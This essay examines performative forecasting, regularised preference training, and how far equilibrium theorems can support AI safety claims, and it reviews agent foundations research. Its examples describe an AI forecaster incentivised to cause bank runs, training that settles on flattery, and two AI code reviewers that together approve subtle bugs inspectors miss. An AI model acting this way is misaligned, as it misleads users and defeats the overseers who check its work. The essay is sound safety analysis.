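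If the forecast does affect the outcome, an honest forecast may not get the best score. Suppose that when the forecast is p, the probability of a bank run is 0.1 + 0.5p. The expected squared error is then 0.1 + 0.3p, which is lowest at p = 0, so the forecaster does best by saying that a run is impossible, although the actual probability is then 10%. The self-consistent forecast, 0.2, has an expected squared error of 0.16 instead of 0.1.

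Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast is not self-consistent for some responses, even among contractions with a single self-consistent forecast. If the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly zero. With two possible outcomes, one can design a rule that makes the best forecast as accurate as one likes, but the stakes then vary so much that an error near 2/3 might cost millions of pounds while the same error near 1/2 costs a few pence. With three outcomes, no rule can guarantee arbitrary accuracy.

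The consequences are more worrying when there are several self-consistent forecasts. In the example with three, an accurate forecast p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 0.6 and 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9. The forecaster therefore gets the same expected score at 0.1, where the bank will probably survive, as at 0.9, where it will probably fail. If the forecaster isn't limited to accurate forecasts, its best choice is to announce that a run is certain, which makes the probability of a run 94.6% and the expected error only 0.054. An AI system that maximised this score would have an incentive to cause bank runs, even though nobody had given it a goal concerning banks.

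Oesterheld and colleagues recommend training methods that hold the outcome's probability fixed while adjusting the forecast, as retraining does. Under suitable conditions, these lead to self-consistent forecasts without an incentive to bring about predictable events. But the starting point determines which forecast results. If the newspaper's initial forecast were 0.61 instead of 0.59, the bank would probably fail. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that one could use such a system only where there is a single self-consistent forecast and it is desirable. The UK AI Security Institute's agenda still lists what to reward in these situations as an open question.

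A designer could also force the forecast to be unique by adding a penalty of 0.25(p − 0.5)² to the squared error. The penalty pulls every forecast towards 0.5 and makes retraining a contraction, so retraining converges to the same forecast from any start. However, the newspaper's forecast is then wrong, because it settles at 28.5%, and the actual probability of a run at that forecast is 23.1%.

### Adding a penalty to a game

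Such a penalty is a form of regularisation, which can also stop players from chasing each other in a game. Take the game in which x minimises and y maximises the product xy, where gradient play spirals outwards. Add a penalty for each player's distance from zero, so that the payoff becomes

xy + (λ/2)(x² − y²).

With step size η, the players' simultaneous updates are now

x′ = (1 − ηλ)x − ηy and y′ = (1 − ηλ)y + ηx.

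The cross terms cancel when we square and add these, so each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by (1 − ηλ)² + η². For λ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, this is 0.95² + 0.1² = 0.9125. After 100 steps, the players are about 1% as far from equilibrium as at the start. But the penalty must be strong enough for the step size. With λ = 0.04 and the same step size, the factor is 1.002 and the players still spiral outwards.

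This penalty leaves the equilibrium at zero only because it pulls the players towards zero. Designers usually don't know where the equilibrium is, so they have to pull the players towards some other point. Suppose the players choose heads with probabilities 1/2 + x and 1/2 + y, and the penalty pulls x towards 0.4 and y towards 0. The table shows how the equilibrium moves when η = 0.1.

| λ | Squared distance after each step, compared with before | Equilibrium probabilities of heads |
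|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 50% and 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 50.4% and 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.9125 | 58% and 66% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 70% and 70% |

A stronger penalty makes the players converge faster, but to a point further from the equilibrium of the original game.

### Nash learning from human feedback

AI developers use the same idea when they train language models on human preferences. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model to score each response and then trains the language model to earn high scores. Single scores can't represent cyclic preferences, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles can arise in a group even if each person's preferences are consistent.

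*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the scores with a game. Two players each submit a response to the same prompt, and a player's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers their response. A policy is a distribution over responses, and in equilibrium no other policy beats either player's policy more than half the time. If the preferences among A, B and C form a symmetric cycle, the equilibrium policy chooses each a third of the time.

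Munos and colleagues also penalise each player for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They prove that the game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, plays the current policy against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. After T steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound holds for the last policy, not just the average of the policies over all steps.

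The guarantee gets weaker as the penalty shrinks. To reduce the bound to 0.01, the algorithm needs about 80,000 steps with τ = 0.1 and 8 million with τ = 0.01. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm can adjust the probability of every response separately, which isn't possible for a neural network. Munos and colleagues adapted the method to language models and tested it on summarising text. Playing against intermediate mixtures of the current policy and the reference worked better than playing against either alone, but the experiment can't show that training reached the equilibrium.

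The equilibrium of the regularised game can be far from that of the original. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the regularised equilibrium as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better responses more often, but not always. Suppose 60% of people prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, and the reference policy flatters 10% of the time. Without a penalty for departing from the reference policy, the equilibrium policy always flatters. A penalty with weight τ makes the odds of flattery equal to the reference odds multiplied by e^(0.1/τ), so the policy flatters 23% of the time if τ = 0.1, 45% if τ = 0.05 and over 99.9% if τ = 0.01.

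In this case the penalty keeps the model more honest, and Munos and colleagues mention staying close to a known safe policy as one reason to use such a penalty. But if the reference policy flattered 90% of the time and most people preferred honesty, the same penalty would preserve the flattery, and the uniqueness theorem would still hold.

### Getting the last model to converge

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) compares algorithms separately on how fast they approach the regularised equilibrium and the original one. An algorithm can aim for the original by pulling players towards their own previous positions instead of towards a point that never changes. In the game xy, for example, each round could add the penalty (λ/2)((x − xₜ)² − (y − yₜ)²), where xₜ and yₜ are the players' current positions. The players then move to the equilibrium of that round's game. With λ = 0.5,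 each round more than halves their distance from the original equilibrium at (0, 0). The penalty vanishes once they stop moving, so it doesn't shift the final equilibrium. However, this method requires solving a new game every round.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to policies with shared parameters, such as neural networks. It first shows that ordinary self-play converges in the last iterate if the penalty for leaving the reference policy is strong enough, but may be unstable otherwise. Adding a second penalty, for moving away from a recent version of the policy, means the reference penalty no longer has to be strong. The method still includes the reference penalty, so it converges to the regularised equilibrium.

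Tiapkin and colleagues still have to assume that a policy with a small gradient is close to a best response. They verify their assumptions for some families of policies but not for large language models, and write that they can't guarantee global convergence without extra structure. They also tested a practical version of their method on language models, with competitive results.

Convergence also depends on what the players can observe. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that if players in a zero-sum game see only their own payoffs, no algorithm can guarantee that the last iterate's error shrinks faster than T^(−1/4), while the average strategy's error can shrink as fast as T^(−1/2). *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) closes this gap for players who also see each other's actions. A developer who trains both players can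 easily give them this information, which market participants rarely have. But this proof too requires linear payoffs.

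## How much can an existence result support a safety claim?

Suppose a developer trains two AI systems against each other and has a theorem about the game they play. To get from the theorem to the claim that the trained systems are safe, the developer needs five premises:

1. The real systems and their training meet the theorem's assumptions.
2. Training ends at an equilibrium.
3. It ends at the equilibrium the developer intended.
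4. The systems stay there once people use them.
5. The systems are safe at that equilibrium.

An existence theorem proves none of these premises. If premise 1 is true, there is an equilibrium for training to reach, which rules out one way premise 2 could be false. But anyone who can show that training has reached an equilibrium doesn't need a theorem to know that one exists. Existence theorems are therefore most useful early, when researchers are deciding whether to look for an equilibrium.

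### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

Suppose two AI systems review the same programs, and one program in ten has a bug. Both systems can recognise every bug. The developer can't check every verdict, so each reviewer earns 1 point whenever the two agree. For now, each reviewer can either report honestly or approve everything.

The two reviewers always agree, and each earns 1 point per program, if both report honestly or if both approve everything. A reviewer who switched from either strategy to the other would disagree with their partner on 10% of programs and earn only 0.9 points per program. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, but honest reporting catches every bug and approving everything misses them all. A proof that a safe equilibrium exists would be correct here, but the developer would still need to establish premise 3.

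Suppose the developer also inspects 20% of programs at random and fines a reviewer 6 points for each buggy program it approved. Approving everything then lowers a reviewer's average payoff by 0.12 points per program. If both reviewers approve everything, each earns 0.88 but could earn 0.9 by reporting honestly. If one reviewer reports honestly, the other earns 1 by doing the same and 0.78 by approving everything. Honest reporting is now the only equilibrium, so every equilibrium is safe.

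| Premise | "A safe equilibrium exists" | "Every equilibrium is safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assumptions hold | Takes this for granted | Takes this for granted |
| 2. Training reaches an equilibrium | Shows only that there is one to reach | Doesn't help, and would be true even if there were none |
| 3. It is the intended one | Doesn't help | Makes this unnecessary |
| 4. The systems stay there | Doesn't help | Makes a move to another equilibrium harmless |
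| 5. It is safe | Proves this only for the equilibrium in the proof | Proves this, if the definition of safety is right |

As a rough illustration, suppose the developer is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it. The probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If one percentage point of the 10% doubt about premise 2 is doubt that any equilibrium exists, an existence theorem raises that probability to 60%. A theorem about every equilibrium leaves only premises 1, 2 and 4 in doubt, which raises the probability to 73%.

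Premise 4 can fail without any visible change. After a year of honest reviews, the developer might save money by inspecting only 10% of programs. Honesty is still an equilibrium, so the current reviewers have no reason to change. But two reviewers who approve everything would now earn 0.94 each, more than either could get by switching, so the next pair of systems might learn to approve everything.

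### When assumptions are only nearly true

With 20% inspections, a reviewer whose partner approves everything gains only 0.02 points by being honest. If training stops once neither reviewer can gain more than 0.02, it could stop with both approving everything. Every exact equilibrium in this game is safe, but some ε-Nash equilibria with ε = 0.02 are not. The prover–estimator debate theorem covers approximate equilibria, but only very close approximations.

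The assumptions about the inspectors may also be slightly wrong. If they miss 20% of bugs at random, the average penalty for approving everything falls from 0.12 to 0.096. Two reviewers who approve everything then get a payoff of 0.904 each, which restores the unsafe equilibrium. The existence theorem still holds, because its conclusion is too weak for this error to make it false.

In this case the practical risk is small. A reviewer still scores higher by being honest if the other reviewer is honest about more than 2% of programs, so training would probably lead to honesty unless both reviewers started out approving almost everything. A penalty of 60 points would remove the unsafe equilibrium again and leave plenty of room for error.

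But no fine is large enough if the inspectors always miss the same 20% of bugs, say the subtle ones. Two reviewers who report obvious bugs and approve subtle ones would agree on every program and never pay a fine. Each would earn 1 point per program, the most anyone can earn, so neither would have a reason to change. The proof that honesty is the only equilibrium is valid, but it covers only two strategies and this is a third, so premise 1 is false.

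### What agent foundations researchers claim

Researchers in agent foundations rarely claim to have established all five premises, or even to be trying to. Much of the field began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, contains five reviews by outside experts and four by the foundation's own advisers. Nate Soares of MIRI replied to one complaint about slow algorithms that "we're not looking for practical algorithms" (Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*).

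In an email that Soares published with the replies, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the steps the researchers had in mind. People first joke that it might be dangerous to be the one holding an AI system's off switch. Then they realise that nobody knows how to make a system indifferent to whether someone uses the switch. Later they solve the problem for a system with unlimited computing power, and much later for real machine learning. Yudkowsky thought progress at the time consisted mainly of "conceptual clarity". Alex Altair, an independent researcher, similarly writes in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that the goal is to use proofs to understand how systems behave, not "anything like provably-safe AGI".

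It would therefore be unfair to treat these results as failed safety proofs. Their value depends on whether they help in some other way.

### Refuting claims of impossibility

An existence theorem can refute a claim that something is impossible, because one example is enough. Soares lists questions that such results answered, including whether a large set of strategies can have the grain of truth property. Reflective oracles provide such a set.

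Another example is a program that installs a new version of itself only if it can prove the new version is trustworthy. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. This seems to prevent the program from trusting a new version that reasons the same way.

One of the reviewed papers, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, implements a way around this in a theorem prover. It assumes that certain enormous sets exist. A system with n + 1 such assumptions can trust what a system with n of them proves. A program that starts with 100 assumptions can therefore have a long chain of successors, each trusted by the one before, but the chain has to end.

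An outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's collection called this "an important milestone" and estimated that only about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. The reviewer noted that nobody had tried it on an actual self-updating program. Both foundation advisers who assessed the paper doubted that the problem would arise, because they expected AI systems to rely more on heuristics or probabilities than on formal proofs.

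Soares replied that if heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, they probably won't work very well either. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that heuristics will work if they approximate something that does. Soares also agreed that people "more-or-less trust themselves most of the time" without any such proof. The paper refutes an argument about systems that trust only proofs, so its importance for safety depends on how closely real systems resemble them.

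### Removing confusion

The other two papers got harsher reviews, but they are better evidence that this kind of research can clear up confusion. *Inductive Coherence* describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that respects the logical relations between them. For example, the probabilities of two statements that can't both be true shouldn't add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* deals with learning from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π.

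Soares conceded that neither paper was very compelling on its own, but MIRI was interested because the simplest methods for achieving the two goals were incompatible. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers was unimpressed by *Inductive Coherence* but thought this conflict might lead to something more exciting. Researchers had learned from the two minor existence results what a better one would have to do, and the conflict led to logical induction, which achieves both goals with a single criterion.

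Theorems can also help people find which assumption fails, as Hahn argued in defending general equilibrium theory. In the code review example, the developer can learn from the proof to check how often inspectors look, how many bugs they miss and how large the fine is. The proof gives no reason to check whether the missed bugs are all of one kind, because the model doesn't distinguish between kinds of bug.

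### The reviewers' objections

The adviser who assessed *Inductive Coherence* for Open Philanthropy objected, under the heading "Perfection vs Safety", that guaranteeing a system will eventually reason well doesn't make it safe. The system could still be dangerous, because the guarantee allows it to be certain of something false today if more computing time would correct the mistake. A system that misses patterns can be safe if it estimates its uncertainty accurately. The adviser preferred research on flaws in real systems, such as work that showed a popular learning algorithm was systematically overoptimistic and then corrected the problem.

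Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile but thought other researchers would do it anyway. On running time, Soares pointed out that earlier theories of ideal reasoning couldn't be computed at all, so even an absurdly slow algorithm was progress. This is a good reply to someone asking whether a concept makes sense, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know what a system will do before it runs out of time.

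The paper on delays assumes that one of the available forecasters already makes the best possible predictions. An outside reviewer didn't expect this to hold in practice, and found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to allow unlimited computing power in a problem that exists only because computing power is limited. An adviser objected to the general strategy of trying very hard to find a model that includes the truth, and would rather assume that the model is wrong in some way and make the system robust to the mistake. The reviewers who agree on subtle bugs are a reason to take this objection seriously, since being more careful with the fine would not have revealed them.

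The reviews also found gaps in that paper's main proof. Before seeing them, Soares had written that it would be quite surprising if anyone called the result incorrect. The reviewer thought the proof could probably be repaired, and Jessica Taylor, a coauthor, later published clarifications.

According to Soares, most of the remaining disagreement was about how hard it is to align smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and whether basic research can change which kind of AI people build first. One adviser had expected developers to train systems whose reliability would be "ultimately an empirical question", which is a fair description of today's leading models. Developments so far therefore support the advisers' view on the second question. The first is still open. If Soares is right that alignment is hard without this understanding, the lack of it is a reason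 to worry about current systems, even though the theorems haven't provided that understanding.

### Theory without experiments

In *Agent foundations*, Altair describes the field as somewhere between mathematics and science. Researchers want to understand something in the real world but work almost entirely by thinking and proving theorems. Altair finds it hard to see how experiments would help, because powerful agents don't exist yet and current AI models don't show the relevant behaviour. Altair prefers to compare the field to the theory of computation, much of which Alan Turing worked out in 1936, before anyone had built a modern computer.

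A reader commenting on *Agent foundations* objected that this example is misleading, because people remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and because computation may be unusually easy to formalise. Another reader replied that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that Einstein and others made great progress by thinking.

The first reader's more important point was that people and current AI models are already agents to some extent. If a theory of agency implies nothing about them, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about more powerful systems. Altair answered that "experiments" had meant running code, not all contact with reality, and that the aim is a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little over three years of work, Altair didn't yet have a theory with claims strong enough to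 test.

That is a reasonable position at an early stage of research, but it means the work can't yet support premise 1 for any real system. Some tests may already be possible. Another commenter predicted that language models would be reasonably good at continuing the output of randomly chosen programs without special training, as a theory of ideal prediction suggests. Experiments apparently confirmed this, though the commenter called the connection "very loose".

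### How similar is the situation in economics?

Economists could observe working markets. Even after they failed to prove that prices reach equilibrium, they could see that shops usually had bread to sell. They could also recreate Scarf's economy in a laboratory and watch prices cycle. If one of their assumptions was badly wrong, they had some chance of noticing it in the data.

People who want to align systems more capable than any that exist don't have this advantage. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair writes that we may get only one chance to build something safe, and concludes that theory is unusually important. But having few chances to observe a failure also makes theory less reliable, because a false premise could go unnoticed until it causes an accident. An existence theorem therefore deserves less trust as support for a safety claim here than in economics, even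 if there is less other evidence to rely on.

On the other hand, AI developers can choose what they build and test it repeatedly. A developer can train the same pair of reviewers a thousand times, save copies along the way and plant bugs to see how many the reviewers approve. These tests provide direct evidence about premises 2, 3 and 5, and most of them are safe to run on weak systems. But a stronger system may find a strategy that weaker ones never tried, such as approving only the bugs that inspectors can't recognise.

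Economists know from the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem why they couldn't prove uniqueness of equilibrium in general. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, an unfinished forum post, points out that critics of agent foundations have no such result. Researchers in agent foundations try, fail and give up, which leaves open whether the goal is impossible or just difficult.

### What changes when proofs are cheap

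AI systems now prove theorems that experts could not, including the one that settled how hard it is to find approximate equilibria. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, describe AI as solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics "at a remarkable clip". Computers can also check proofs line by line, which would prevent gaps like the one in the paper on delays.

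In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked its outside reviewers how hard it would be for someone else to derive similar results. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results on delays in a day or two. If an AI system can do it in an hour, proving a theorem is less impressive, and a funder learns very little from asking how hard it would be. The foundation's other question, whether the result matters, then becomes more important.

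Making proofs easier to produce could improve safety arguments. Researchers who showed only that a safe equilibrium exists, because proving more was too hard, can now try to prove that every equilibrium is safe. They can also drop assumptions one at a time and see which conclusions still hold, as Hahn and Solow did by hand. But a proof checker would have accepted the proof about honest code reviewers, because it can't detect that the model omits a third strategy available to real reviewers.

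Someone still has to decide which statements are worth proving, and AI models seem to be worse at this kind of judgement than experienced researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with clear differences in score. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

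The test is small, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points for each model. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed, and the proposals were for empirical research, so it provides only indirect evidence about choosing theorems. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions, so Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

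Other tests suggest that models are much better at pursuing a question than at choosing one. Hall and Myers mention analyses in which AI's "experimental research taste" now exceeds a human expert baseline. In their own test, the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) asked models to write research proposals using only literature available in 2025. The proposals matched the ideas that researchers published in 2026 only 18% as well as human researchers' work did. This result is weaker evidence, since a good idea may be one that nobody else pursued.

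Developers have responded by giving AI systems the parts of safety research that a computer can score. Anthropic built automated researchers that try to fix one known failure at a time, using a benchmark to measure whether each fix works. As frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, people still have to decide which measures are worth improving. They also have to decide what to include in the game that a theorem describes. A developer could ask an AI system to search the code review game for unsafe equilibria. It would quickly find the one in which both reviewers approve subtle bugs, but only if whoever wrote down the game had included two kinds of bug.
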